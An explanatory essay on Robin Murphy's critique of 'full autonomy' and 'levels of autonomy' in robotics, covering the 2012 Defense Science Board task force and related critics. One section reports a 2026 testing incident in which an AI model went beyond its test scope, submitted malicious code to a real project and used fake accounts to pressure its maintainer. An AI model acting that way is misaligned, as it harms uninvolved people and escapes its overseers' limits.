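# Robin Murphy's critique of "full autonomy" and "levels of autonomy" in robotics

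## Robin Murphy and what she means by autonomy

Robin Murphy is an American computer scientist who studies robots for disaster response and criticizes how roboticists and their customers talk about autonomy. She makes three main claims. The first is that no robot is fully autonomous, because none does its whole job in all conditions without depending on people. The second is that "levels of autonomy," scales that rank machines in steps from full human control to no human control, are a poor guide to design. The third is that handovers, in which control passes between robot and human, are a common point of failure. In each case, she wants engineers to consider the joint human-machine system, meaning the people and machines that do a job together, and not just the robot.

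The claims are easy to misread without her definition of autonomy, which differs from the everyday one. Some of their best-known wording comes from a Pentagon committee she co-chaired, and some from an article she wrote with a colleague, David Woods.

### Murphy's work

Murphy, whom Texas A&M Engineering now lists as a professor emeritus, came to the subject through fieldwork. In 2001 her team, then at the University of South Florida, took robots to the wreckage of the World Trade Center, the first recorded use of rescue robots at a disaster site. She has since assisted at more than 20 other disasters, including Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. The robots moved, communicated and sensed badly, but in *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post on the blog of the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), she wrote that the limiting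 factor was instead the mismatch between the robots and what human minds could manage in those surroundings. That finding drew her into human-robot interaction, the study of how people and robots work together, and in 2001 she co-chaired an early study of the field for two US research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation.

In the same post, Murphy explained how she and Woods came to write the 2009 article. Woods had texted her to drop everything and read *Moral Machines*, a book on machine ethics that had annoyed him. Murphy was already tired of people treating the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as a standard for real robots, and she drafted alternative laws one Saturday morning. Woods added examples of how automation fails and, by her account, much better prose. She insisted on three laws, to mirror Asimov's, though she agreed with Woods that anyone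 who really wanted laws would do better to start over. In the article, published in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, Murphy and Woods make the people who deploy robots responsible for safety and call for smooth handovers.

In 2010 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, set up a task force to find out how the military could make more use of autonomy. Murphy co-chaired it with James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. In its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the task force concluded that the armed services were underusing capabilities that already worked, such as automatic takeoff and landing. It also told the Pentagon to abandon levels of autonomy and stated that "there exist no fully autonomous systems."

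That statement comes from a committee of two chairs and ten other members, including academics, retired generals and an admiral, and employees of defense contractors, so readers cannot take any one sentence as Murphy's own wording. She is somewhat more careful when she speaks for herself. On her website she writes that robots "rarely" complete an entire process by themselves, which leaves room for exceptions. A later briefing of hers, *Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems and HADR* (humanitarian assistance and disaster relief), presents the committee's findings on Defense Science Board slides and her own view on a final slide headed "My Personal Assessment." There she wrote that AI supports human capabilities but "does not replace humans," and she called the task force's design framework a good start. So she supports the general direction of the committee's work, though perhaps not every phrase.

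She also gives her own views in her textbook, *Introduction to AI Robotics* (second edition, 2019), and in her writing on science fiction, which includes a book and website, both called *Robotics Through Science Fiction*, and columns in the journal *Science Robotics*. She told Texas A&M Engineering that the columns typically trace when a robotics topic first appeared in fiction, what writers predicted and what they got right. In a column on robot learning, she identified two common errors: the beliefs that robots learn as easily as people do and that learning leads to sentience. She sees a similar confusion about the word "autonomy."

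### Computational and political autonomy

In *Autonomy*, on her website Robotics Through Science Fiction, Murphy distinguishes two meanings of the word. Computational autonomy is the capability to perform a task independently. Political autonomy is freedom from anyone else's authority, which she calls the "you're not the boss of me" sense. Her example is Gort, the robot in the original film of *The Day the Earth Stood Still*. She writes that roboticists use the word in the computational sense, but many people understand it in the political one.

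She traces the engineering use of the word to the fly-ball governor, a device that kept steam engines running at a steady speed. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms. If it runs too fast, the weights swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve, so the engine slows. If it runs too slowly, the weights drop and the valve opens. Nobody has to adjust the valve, and for Murphy this makes the governor autonomous in the computational sense. It has no political autonomy, because it cannot choose a different speed for reasons of its own.

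Computational autonomy comes in what Murphy calls levels of initiative, of which she gives three:

- The machine performs the task without supervision.
- The machine may change the constraints on how it performs the task.
- The machine may change the task itself.

For example, a rescue team might send a drone to photograph a damaged building. With the least initiative, the drone flies the planned route with nobody watching. With more, it may drop below the planned altitude when smoke blocks the camera. With the most, it may stop photographing the building and go to look at a person waving from a nearby roof.

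Murphy criticizes levels of autonomy but uses levels of initiative herself. The two positions are compatible if the levels of initiative describe one task at a time. A drone could have wide freedom to choose its route but none to choose which building it photographs, so no single number would describe the whole machine. Murphy also writes of initiative that a machine "is permitted," which implies that someone grants it rather than the robot taking charge of itself.

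### Bounded rationality and delegation

Murphy's other main support is bounded rationality, the principle from economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon that no agent chooses with perfect knowledge and unlimited thought. The task force applies the principle to robots, saying that the available information, computation time, and algorithms limit what a machine can do. It concludes that designers determine how independent an unmanned vehicle is. Murphy (2019) teaches much the same thing in *Automation and Autonomy*, a set of lecture slides for her textbook. She says a robot may adapt or replan when something unexpected happens, but it "cannot go beyond what it was programmed to do."

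Her 2009 post gives the example of a researcher who told the press that a robot obeyed Asimov's First Law, which forbids harming humans, because it avoided people. The robot was actually avoiding sources of heat, which include people, and had no concept of a person to protect.

The argument has a gap, though, because Simon's principle shows that every agent has limits but not who set them. People are also boundedly rational, and nobody programmed them. To conclude from a robot's limits that its designers fixed its independence, Murphy and the task force need a further premise about how engineers build robots. Whether machines stay within the bounds their designers intend is a separate question.

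Based on these materials, the task force adopted a deliberately undemanding working rule that any capability people delegate to a machine counts as autonomous. It considered and rejected two other tests, whether a machine performs better than people and whether it takes initiative. Planning software can produce better plans than a human without appearing to take any initiative. A system that monitors a vehicle's health may take the initiative to reroute signals around a fault without finding the best solution. Both are autonomous under the rule because people have delegated a job to them.

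Murphy gives the example of someone buying an aircraft. The buyer should say which functions the machine is to perform, rather than "I want an autonomous plane." For instance, the machine could take over flying and navigation and alert the pilot when needed, so that the pilot can concentrate on recognizing targets. Engineers can then see what the pilot will still be doing, which the request for "an autonomous plane" leaves out.

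Murphy's later briefing applies the same approach to the drones that searched the Champlain Towers South site in Surfside, Florida, after the apartment building collapsed in 2021. Squads from several agencies made about 600 flights for four general purposes. Only mapping used autonomous flight, and people still processed the images by hand afterward. Murphy classes all four as joint activities. She notes that flying was easy but processing the data fast enough to share it was hard, and better obstacle avoidance on the drone would not have helped with the processing.

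A drawback of the delegation rule is that it settles part of the argument by definition. If autonomy means a capability that people hand over, within limits they set, then it always involves people, and the claim that no robot is fully autonomous is partly true by definition. How much a given robot needs people once it is at work is still a factual question.

### Automation and autonomy in the textbook

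Chapter 3 of *Introduction to AI Robotics* draws a line that the task force's rule leaves out, between automation and autonomy. Murphy's typical automated machine is a factory arm that repeats the same movement over parts that always arrive in the same position. Her typical autonomous machine is a robot exploring Mars, where engineers can only estimate the conditions and a signal from Earth takes too long to arrive. She compares the two kinds of system on four aspects:

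| Aspect | Automation | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | Carries out a plan, perhaps the same one forever | Keeps generating new plans |
| Actions | Deterministic: engineers can model exactly what will happen | Non-deterministic: the system is too complex to model that way |
| Model of the world | Closed: the model contains everything relevant | Open: the model is only partly correct |
| Knowledge | Signals, such as a sensor reading | Symbols, such as the label "door" |

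*Automation vs Autonomy*, a course reading guide to the chapter, lists these as "four sliders," and Murphy tells students that a real design will probably draw on both automation and autonomy. On her website, she compares the choice between them to choosing Cartesian or spherical coordinates in calculus, where each set of modeling assumptions is convenient for different problems. In *Architectures for Autonomy*, her slides for the following chapter, Murphy (2019) adds that the profession is divided in the same way. AI researchers tend to want robots that do the right thing in an open world, while many engineers prefer a closed world in which they can guarantee the robot's actions.

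An autonomous robot needs rich sensing because it has to detect when the world differs from its model. Murphy warns that new software alone therefore cannot always make a robot autonomous if it was built for automation or remote control. The robot may have no spare electrical power for extra sensors, or no surface to mount them on. Autonomy also calls for different programming, based on artificial intelligence rather than the stable control loops used in automation.

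Autonomy also matters because of the ways it can fail. A robot may do exactly what its programmers wrote but not what they meant, and it can develop a kind of tunnel vision if it works from wrong assumptions about its surroundings. Other failures come from what Murphy calls the substitution myth, the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a person's task without changing the rest of the work. Designers who believe this tend to forget the person who must step in when something goes wrong.

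Murphy's two ways of separating automation from autonomy do not fully agree. By the textbook's four aspects, the steam-engine governor is automation, because it makes one fixed response to one mechanical signal in a setting its builders understood well. Yet it is her standard example of an autonomous machine. She seems to use "autonomous" both broadly, for any machine that does a job without human intervention, and narrowly, for machines that cope with an open world. The task force's rule uses the broad sense, which is more useful for following her critique.

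### Woods, Bradshaw and the circle of critics

David Woods, Murphy's co-author, is a professor at Ohio State University. His field, cognitive systems engineering, studies how to design for jobs in which people and machines share the perceiving, planning and deciding. In *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Ohio State's press release for his article with Murphy, Woods complained that "our cultural view of robots has always been anti-people, pro-robot."

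Jeffrey Bradshaw, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, works on teamwork between people and software agents or robots. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) put interdependence, or who needs what from whom during a job, at the center of robot design.

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 essay by Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, divides autonomy differently from Murphy. It distinguishes self-sufficiency, the ability to manage alone, from self-directedness, freedom from outside control. A machine can have more of one than the other. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than their managers allowed, but a mistake would have been so expensive that a large team of engineers directed them closely. The opposite error is to give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify. Self-directedness is closer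 to Murphy's levels of initiative than to her political autonomy, though it sounds like the latter. The essay treats self-directedness as something that designers and operators grant in larger or smaller amounts, whereas Murphy treats political autonomy as a misunderstanding to clear up.

These critics agree on the main points and have worked together for years. The 2009 article by Murphy and Woods appeared in a column on human-centered computing that Bradshaw edited with Robert Hoffman and Kenneth Ford. Murphy recalls that Hoffman saw the article's potential and that it was published after a discussion with Bradshaw. Woods then sat on the 2012 task force, which cited the 2009 article and several of his other works. In 2013, Woods, Bradshaw and Hoffman helped write the "myths" essay for the same column in response to the task force's report. The essay commended the board's "thoughtful work"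 without disclosing that Woods had served on the task force. *Seven Cardinal Virtues of Human-Machine Teamwork* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which Woods also co-wrote, followed with design principles. In her 2019 textbook, Murphy teaches the task force's list of design trade-offs and the substitution myth, for which the 2013 essay cites an earlier paper by Woods.

The critics may still be right, but their agreement is not independent confirmation, because the article, the report, the essay and the textbook come mostly from one group of colleagues. The other members of the task force, who included people from Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and BAE Systems, offer some outside support. Bradshaw and colleagues report that the task force unanimously found definitions of levels irrelevant to the real problems. But those members reached that view on a committee that Murphy co-chaired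 and Woods served on.

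## Full autonomy: the claim that every robot depends on people

The 2012 Defense Science Board task force denied that fully autonomous systems exist in order to encourage the military to use autonomy. The word "autonomy" made some military leaders picture computers taking uncontrolled action, and the task force thought this fear was keeping useful machines out of service. It wanted commanders to know that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree.

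### The argument

The task force never sets out its reasoning as a formal argument, but its reasons amount to this:

1. Designers fix the limits on what a machine can do.
2. People set the machine's goals and supervise it at some level.
3. The machine performs well only in some conditions.
4. Therefore, no machine does its whole job in all conditions without depending on people.

A machine may need nobody while it is running, even though its designers limited what it can do. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a thermostat, which handles its narrow task without help until it drifts out of calibration. The limits start to matter when conditions change. A home thermostat would be useless as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica, and someone has to know that before installing it there.

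The argument depends mainly on the premise about conditions, which also has the best support. The task force explains that software can find the best answer only for situations that engineers understand well or have modeled completely. Outside those situations, it tends to be brittle, meaning it works well until it fails abruptly. Bradshaw and colleagues add that most machines are built around fixed tasks and goals, while their users keep changing what they want.

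The premise about supervision is weaker because "at some level" is vague. It covers both a pilot watching live video and a manager reading a summary a week later. A machine that worked alone for a month would still count as supervised if somebody eventually checked on it.

### The comparison with soldiers

The Defense Science Board task force argued that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no soldier, sailor, airman or Marine is. Bradshaw and colleagues develop the comparison with the example of a Navy SEAL on a mission. He relies on teammates for work that no individual could do, even though most people would call him highly autonomous. The team in turn relies on the wider Navy and on other units nearby.

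One objection is that if even a SEAL is not fully autonomous, then nothing could be, and the claim is not specific to robots. The task force's sentence would be true of any future robot, even one with all the judgment and adaptability of an experienced soldier.

The objection is correct, but by comparing robots to soldiers the task force may have conceded more than it wanted to, since armies send soldiers out of contact for days and trust them to improvise. A robot that depended on people only as much as a soldier does would be far more independent than anything the task force reviewed.

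Even if the claim is true by definition, it can be a useful reminder. Commanders plan for a soldier's need for orders, supplies and a way to report back. They may not plan for the same needs when they buy a robot, especially if the seller calls it autonomous. The task force reported that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol by unmanned aircraft. A buyer who took "unmanned" to mean that few people were involved would have budgeted for too few staff.

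That figure is also a reason to ask how many people a robot needs, what they do and how quickly they must respond, rather than whether it is fully autonomous. The answers differ between robots and change as the technology improves, so evidence can settle these questions.

### Autonomous functions and autonomous systems

A single function can be fully autonomous even if the system around it is not. The task force's definition allows this because any capability that people delegate to a machine qualifies as autonomous. An aircraft that lands without a pilot's help has full autonomy over landing but not over the whole mission, which includes deciding where to fly and what to do with the pictures it takes.

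The Defense Science Board report is inconsistent in its wording about full autonomy. It denies in its chapter on technical issues that fully autonomous systems exist, but in its section on spacecraft it describes degrees of autonomy "ranging from limited to full." At the upper end, a satellite carries out a full set of tasks without operator involvement. The report also describes a Naval Research Laboratory ground station for small satellites as "completely automated."

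The two statements are consistent if "full" refers to a list of delegated tasks in one and to the whole job in the other. A satellite might point its own antenna, manage its own power and correct its own faults for years, but people would still choose what it observes and use the results.

Whether a robot needs people depends on how broadly its job is defined. A thermostat can keep a room at 68 degrees by itself, but keeping a family comfortable also requires someone to choose the temperature and notice when the furnace breaks. Murphy and the task force nearly always define the job broadly because they care about whether the user gets the intended result, while companies that sell robots have reason to define it narrowly.

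### The substitution myth

Murphy uses the substitution myth to explain what happens when buyers forget the rest of the job. She credits the term to Woods and Erik Hollnagel, another researcher in cognitive systems engineering. In *Substitution Myth*, on Robotics Through Science Fiction, she compares it to buying a car on a tight budget and forgetting about insurance and gas.

Her main example is the welding robots that car manufacturers installed in the 1970s and 1980s. The manufacturers said the robots would replace workers and save on labor. They then had to hire and train as many people to program and maintain the machines, so the number of people on the payroll did not fall. The robots still saved money because they worked faster, made fewer errors, and eliminated some jobs with unusually expensive benefits.

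Murphy cites no figures for this, and the example supports a narrower conclusion than the word "myth" suggests. The robots did take over the welding, and some welders lost their jobs, but the prediction that the rest of the factory would stay the same was wrong. In her 2018 review of the film *Futureworld* on Robotics Through Science Fiction, Murphy grants that manufacturing robots are often still worth buying once the hidden costs are counted, but she complains that companies often do not count them.

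Murphy goes further about disaster response, calling it "nonsensical" to think of a robot as a substitute for a responder or even a search dog. A drone lets a responder look at a chemical spill from a safe distance, which no person or dog could do before. It also raises new questions, such as where its operators can stand without being in the way and who gets the pictures first.

Bradshaw and colleagues explain why the work so rarely shrinks. They cite Woods and Hollnagel's law of stretched systems, which holds that people use any improvement to demand more, instead of doing the same work with less effort. The 2012 task force saw this happen with military drones. Planners had expected to run 20 "orbits," or standing patrols, but demand grew to 85, around the clock. The military needed 30% more analysts to sort through the extra data from Predator drones.

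Automating one task on the Predator can still save a lot of labor, even though total labor rises because commanders ask for more flights. The same Defense Science Board report estimated that letting the aircraft handle its own takeoffs and landings could cut its operating costs by 30%.

Murphy sees the same mistake in the belief that a robot must look like a person to do a person's job. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency, encouraged teams to build humanoid robots for places such as nuclear and chemical plants. Murphy's colleagues in chemical engineering told her it would be cheaper to change the door handles and valve stems so that plants could use ordinary bomb-squad robots.

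Murphy (2025) returned to the subject in a *Science Robotics* column, *Robots in science fiction unload assumptions about freight logistics*, which uses science fiction to argue for specialized robots over general-purpose humanoids in unloading cargo and parcels. In December 2025, MIT News profiled a company that sells such robots to customers including UPS. Its truck-unloading machines are built around an arm adapted from car factories. Paluska, who spoke for the company, said that people are good at solving unusual problems and robots are not. Sellers rarely have a motive to understate what their product can do, so the remark is reasonable evidence that people remain part of the job for now.

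### Whether full autonomy is possible, and whether anyone should want it

The 2013 essay by Bradshaw and colleagues covers much of the same ground in the last four of its seven myths:

| Myth | Their answer |
|---|---|
| 4. Autonomous systems are autonomous | No machine or person is competent in every task and situation |
| 5. Full autonomy removes the need to work with people | The hardest deployments have all depended on human experts |
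| 6. Machines simply replace or multiply human ability | Automating part of a job changes the rest of it |
| 7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable | It is "barely possible," and more automation has costs |

"Barely possible" is weaker than the flat denial by the task force Murphy co-chaired, and the essay also allows for exceptions. It accepts that there is a good case for minimizing human involvement in some factory jobs. It also describes NASA's Remote Agent, software that engineers designed to run a distant spacecraft without human help because radio signals from Earth would arrive too late to deal with urgent problems. The essay's position is therefore closer to Murphy's own "rarely" than to the task force's denial.

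Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that people should often stay involved even if the machine does not need them. A coworker who did every task perfectly alone but could not coordinate with anyone else, they suggest, would be a burden on any team whose goals keep shifting. They conclude that people working with military drones or disaster robots were not just making up for the machine's weaknesses, because the mission called for joint work from the start.

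This argument would hold up better than the task force's if machines became much more capable. However, it applies only to work that people want to do together, and not to tasks like washing dishes, where nobody needs to collaborate with the machine.

The essay also includes a forecast that for "the foreseeable future" even the best machines would lack people's general ability to reason and adapt. That was reasonable in 2013, but it is a weaker basis for the argument now that AI models write software and carry out long tasks on their own.

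### Drones at Surfside

Murphy's own best example is the search at Surfside after the collapse in June 2021. The drones flew the mapping flights themselves, but crews also used them to send live video to the search teams, inspect the structure and take pictures for the public. In her undated briefing slides, Murphy labels the other three uses "remote presence," meaning that a person was looking around through the drone's camera.

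The squads could choose their own equipment. Murphy says they passed over an American drone with the most advanced autonomous obstacle avoidance, which she calls "model X." In her words, it would "optimize a capability but not the system." She says they mostly flew a small Chinese drone, the DJI Mavic 2 Enterprise Duo, which was reliable, easy to carry and recharge, cheap enough to lose, and usable indoors and outdoors, by day and by night.

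This is good evidence about what experienced crews wanted in 2021, but weaker evidence about the limits of autonomy. The crews rejected one product with one advanced feature, and they might have chosen differently if it had been as light and reliable as the alternatives. The three kinds of remote presence also did not require a human pilot in principle. A drone could fly itself, and a structural engineer would still be essential for deciding where to look.

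### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a harder test of the claim, because their builders set out to remove the driver. In *Should cars be fully driverless?* (Dizikes, 2015), David Mindell, a historian and engineer at MIT, said this was the wrong goal. He pointed to 40 years of undersea vehicles, spacecraft and airliners whose makers had promised full automation but kept a person somewhere in the network. He predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind.

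Waymo, which grew out of the Google project that Mindell was criticizing, now carries paying passengers in several US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Its remote staff can view the car's camera feeds and respond when the software requests help, for example by indicating which lane is open at a construction site. Waymo says that they only give advice and that the software drives the car throughout. One person can serve many cars because most cars need no advice most of the time.

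In 2025 Waymo researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse. The researchers work for Waymo, and the company chooses where its cars operate, but those facts are unlikely to account for such a large difference. The result counts against Mindell's prediction that Google's approach would be "more brittle" than one built around a human driver.

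A car could be very safe because people help it often, so safety doesn't establish independence. It is more relevant that nobody in the car or at a remote desk is driving. If the job is to take one passenger across town, a car that finishes the trip without human advice has done the whole job within its service area. Murphy's claim is still true only because it includes the words "in all conditions," since the company decides which streets and weather the car may attempt.

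A driverless taxi service still depends on people to clean and charge the cars, retrieve the ones that get stuck and decide where to operate next. The human role has moved out of the vehicle, as Murphy would expect. People also do much less work per trip than a driver would, which her argument gives no reason to expect. Someone who heard only that "no robot is fully autonomous" might have wrongly concluded in 2015 that the driver's seat would never be empty.

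### Do machines stay within their bounds?

Murphy also argues that machines never exceed the limits people set for them, though people may state those limits poorly. Her 2023 Robohub review, *The Strange*, discusses a novel in which a Martian mineral makes robots smarter but cannot give them abilities they never had. She approves of this idea and writes that real robots will do "whatever we programmed them for," as far as their hardware and circumstances allow. When something goes wrong, she writes, it is because "our programming is imperfect" and people have trouble anticipating consequences.

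An incident in July 2026 tests this claim. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, was measuring the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organizations.

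In the worst case described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

Part of the story fits Murphy's view well, because the bounds on the models were poorly stated. Cyber Daily reported that the institute said it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models toward more extreme methods. The testers also had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because they assumed that models with alignment training, which is supposed to make them act as people intend, would not need to be told.

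The follow-up experiments fit less well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

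The model could often state the relevant limit but crossed it anyway, so the problem wasn't simply a lack of information about who would get hurt. A firmer instruction might still have worked, since being able to say that an attack would hurt someone is different from being ordered not to attack.

Whether Murphy is wrong depends on what "bounds" means. If the bounds are whatever the machine is able to do, it can never exceed them, and neither can anything else. Murphy uses this sense in *Bounded Rationality*, in Robotics Through Science Fiction, when she writes that even clever people "stay within the constraints of their innate abilities." If the bounds are what the designers intended, Mythos 5 plainly exceeded them. One could reply that the designers must have stated their intentions poorly, but if every violation counts as proof of that, no evidence could count against the claim that machines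 stay within their bounds.

The steam-engine governor did not raise this problem, because its builders chose each part and knew what it would do. The developers of Mythos 5 chose its training data and methods, but its behavior came from training rather than from code written line by line, so they had to run tests to find out what they had made. The designers of such a system fix its limits in the sense that their choices cause them, but they do not know in advance what the machine will and will not do, which is what matters to a buyer.

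People can still set firm limits from outside, for instance by cutting off internet access. AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, after the agents had already acted. People were supervising "at some level," as the 2012 task force said they always are, but not closely enough to stop an attack on a stranger.

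The incident does not weaken Murphy's claim about responsibility. In *Beyond Asimov*, Murphy and Woods (2009) attribute a robot's actions to the decisions of the people who build, commission and deploy it, however advanced its autonomy. The testers chose to leave the internet connected and the safeguards off.

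## Levels of autonomy: why Murphy's task force told the Pentagon to drop them

If people remain responsible for what a robot does, they need a way to describe which decisions they have handed to it. They usually use a scale of levels. Carmakers have one, and researchers now propose others for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. When the 2012 task force met, the US armed services were spending time and money on their own scales.

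In their briefing slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, Murphy and Shields (2012) presented the task force's advice that the Pentagon "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy."

### Sheridan's scale

Many of these scales descend from one that the engineer Thomas Sheridan published with William Verplank in 1978, in a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles. It has ten steps, which an online survey of human-robot interaction lists in full. Suppose a drone's battery is running low and someone has to decide whether it should turn back. Six of the steps would work like this:

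| Step | What the computer does | The drone with a low battery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The pilot watches the gauge and decides |
| 4 | Suggests one action | The screen suggests turning back |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The drone turns back once the pilot agrees |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in time | The drone turns back unless the pilot cancels within ten seconds |
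| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The drone turns back and sends a message |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The drone turns back whatever the pilot wants |

The task force says Sheridan meant the scale as a vocabulary for how a person and a machine are sharing the work at any given time during a mission, so a level describes one decision at one moment. Sheridan himself commented in 2018 that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation" (quoted in Canellas and Haga, 2020, *Unsafe At Any Level*).

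The task force therefore had little problem with the scale as Sheridan intended it, but it objected to people using the steps as a development roadmap, with each level a milestone harder to reach than the last.

### What the task force had against levels

The Defense Science Board task force's main complaint was that levels draw engineers' attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with people. If a roadmap calls for a vehicle that can replan its own route, for example, engineers can reach that milestone without asking how the operator will learn that the route has changed. The task force said that engineers working this way often gave too little attention to the displays and tools that show operators whether the machine is pursuing the right priorities, and that nobody trusts the system without them.

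A single level also cannot describe a machine that does several things at once. A surveillance drone might hold its altitude without help, propose a search pattern for the pilot to approve, and leave identifying people in the picture entirely to a human. Those three functions sit near the top, the middle and the bottom of Sheridan's scale. These levels also change during a mission. A drone that the pilot was steering may fly home by itself if it loses its radio link.

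The task force concluded that roadmaps based on levels produce brittle designs. The machine performs its listed functions, but gaps appear between them when conditions change or commanders want something new, and the military adds staff to fill the gaps.

The case against levels is plausible, but it includes no comparison between programs that used them and programs that did not. The task force also blames extra staffing on the rush to get unmanned systems into combat before anyone had worked out how to use them. That rush could have caused some of the same trouble even if designers had not been thinking in levels.

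The task force thought that levels encouraged an "us versus the computer" attitude among commanders, understandably, since the scale ends with the computer ignoring people. It wanted the services to delegate more to computers, not less. For example, the small drones that soldiers carried often needed two people, one to fly and one to watch the raw video. Existing software could have let a soldier name the kind of object to look for and the area to search, then wait for an alert. One person could have run several drones part-time, with an ordinary laptop of the period doing the processing.

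### The replacement: who does what, when and at what cost

The task force's alternative has no ranking of machines. It asks designers to examine a planned system from three angles:

- **Rank of command.** A pilot controls the vehicle and its sensors, a section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander assesses the wider situation and prepares for surprises. At each rank, designers decide which mental tasks go to a person, to a computer or to both.
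- **Phase of the mission.** Software might plan the route and handle takeoff at the start, watch for outdated plans in the middle, and land the aircraft and sort its data at the end. The task force found that most work on autonomy had gone into the routine middle part, such as following a planned route.
- **Trade-offs.** Designers state what the whole system will gain and lose from each new autonomous capability.

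The task force compares adding autonomy to inflating a balloon. The system's capacity grows, but any of five trade-offs can pop the balloon if designers neglect it:

| Trade-off | What designers must balance | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | The system becomes more brittle |
| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | The system sticks to a plan that no longer fits |
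| Impact | Central against distributed control | Coordination becomes expensive |
| Perspectives | Close-up against wide views | People get too much data and decide more slowly |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Collaboration breaks down |

The framework can reveal changes that a level of autonomy does not measure, such as growth in the number of people needed for the military's drone patrols. Some patrols needed 170 people. If all of them had, going from the planned 20 patrols to 85 would have raised the total from 3,400 people to 14,450, even though the aircraft could have stayed at the same level of autonomy.

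The task force treats the rise in demand as a "fitness" problem. Commanders are tempted to run a new capability close to its limits, which leaves little slack for surprises. The task force puts the excess of drone video under "perspectives." Only 5% of the data the Predator collected reached soldiers on foot. More autonomy in steering the aircraft would not have changed that, but software that picked out the important images might have. Automatic takeoff and landing, which the task force lists under "responsibility," would have saved labor elsewhere.

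It is less clear that the framework would have prevented the staffing problem. Commanders asked for more patrols because they wanted what the drones provided, and a designer filling in the table years earlier might not have predicted how many they would want. The framework is a list of good questions, and its value depends on how well people answer them. The task force called it a "candidate" and a "point of departure."

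### Two dimensions, and steps out of order

Bradshaw and colleagues go further than the task force. The first three of the seven myths they reject are that autonomy is a single thing, that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for roadmaps, and that autonomy is a "widget," meaning a separate component of a system. They answer the third by arguing that autonomy describes how a machine, its work and its situation interact, so the same machine can seem autonomous in one place and helpless in another.

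In place of a single ladder, they chart self-sufficiency and self-directedness separately:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine has more freedom than it can handle | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do or direct most of the work | Under-reliance: people hold back a capable machine |

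A roadmap would make the top right corner its goal, but machines there can still fail to let people know what they are doing or what they will do next. Woods calls such capable but uncommunicative machines "strong silent automation." A machine could reach the top of Sheridan's scale without getting any better at keeping people informed.

Bradshaw and colleagues also argue that the steps are not consistently in order. A drone that chooses its route but needs approval for each photograph is not clearly more or less autonomous than one that flies a fixed route but chooses what to photograph.

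Several airlines ran into this difficulty when they wrote explicit levels of cockpit automation into their policies, according to a US aviation report that Jamieson and Skraaning cite in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, and the airlines found that these combinations did not fall into a single order from low to high automation. They revised their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

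Jamieson also attended a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling where a software architect from Schlumberger, an oil services company, asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. That is only an anecdote, but the airlines and drillers are outside Murphy's circle of colleagues, so their experience is more independent support than the "myths" essay.

The critics disagree about how much to reject. Bradshaw and colleagues object to putting autonomy on a single line. The task force calls autonomy "a continuum" that runs from complete human control to high-level supervision, which is still a single line, though one without steps. Like Murphy's levels of initiative, this continuum is consistent with the critique only if it describes one function at a time.

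In that case, though, the argument doesn't fully justify abandoning levels. It shows that nobody should give a whole machine one number for a whole mission, but a scale might still be useful for describing a single decision, such as whether a drone should turn back.

### The case for keeping levels

Defenders of levels have made similar concessions. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman, who study how people work with automation, argued that scales are most useful when applied to each subtask, and that a level for a whole job is an average. In *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*, Endsley treats the level as a choice that designers make separately for functions such as guidance and targeting, and that can change as needs change. This version of levels avoids two of the task force's objections, since it allows a machine to be at several levels at once and move between them,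 but designers who use it could still forget about the displays.

The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a debate on the question in 2018, beginning with a paper by David Kaber, an industrial engineer. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) summarizes his position that designers need more detailed accounts of how people respond at each level. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he also called levels "handy" and was reluctant to discard them without a suitable replacement.

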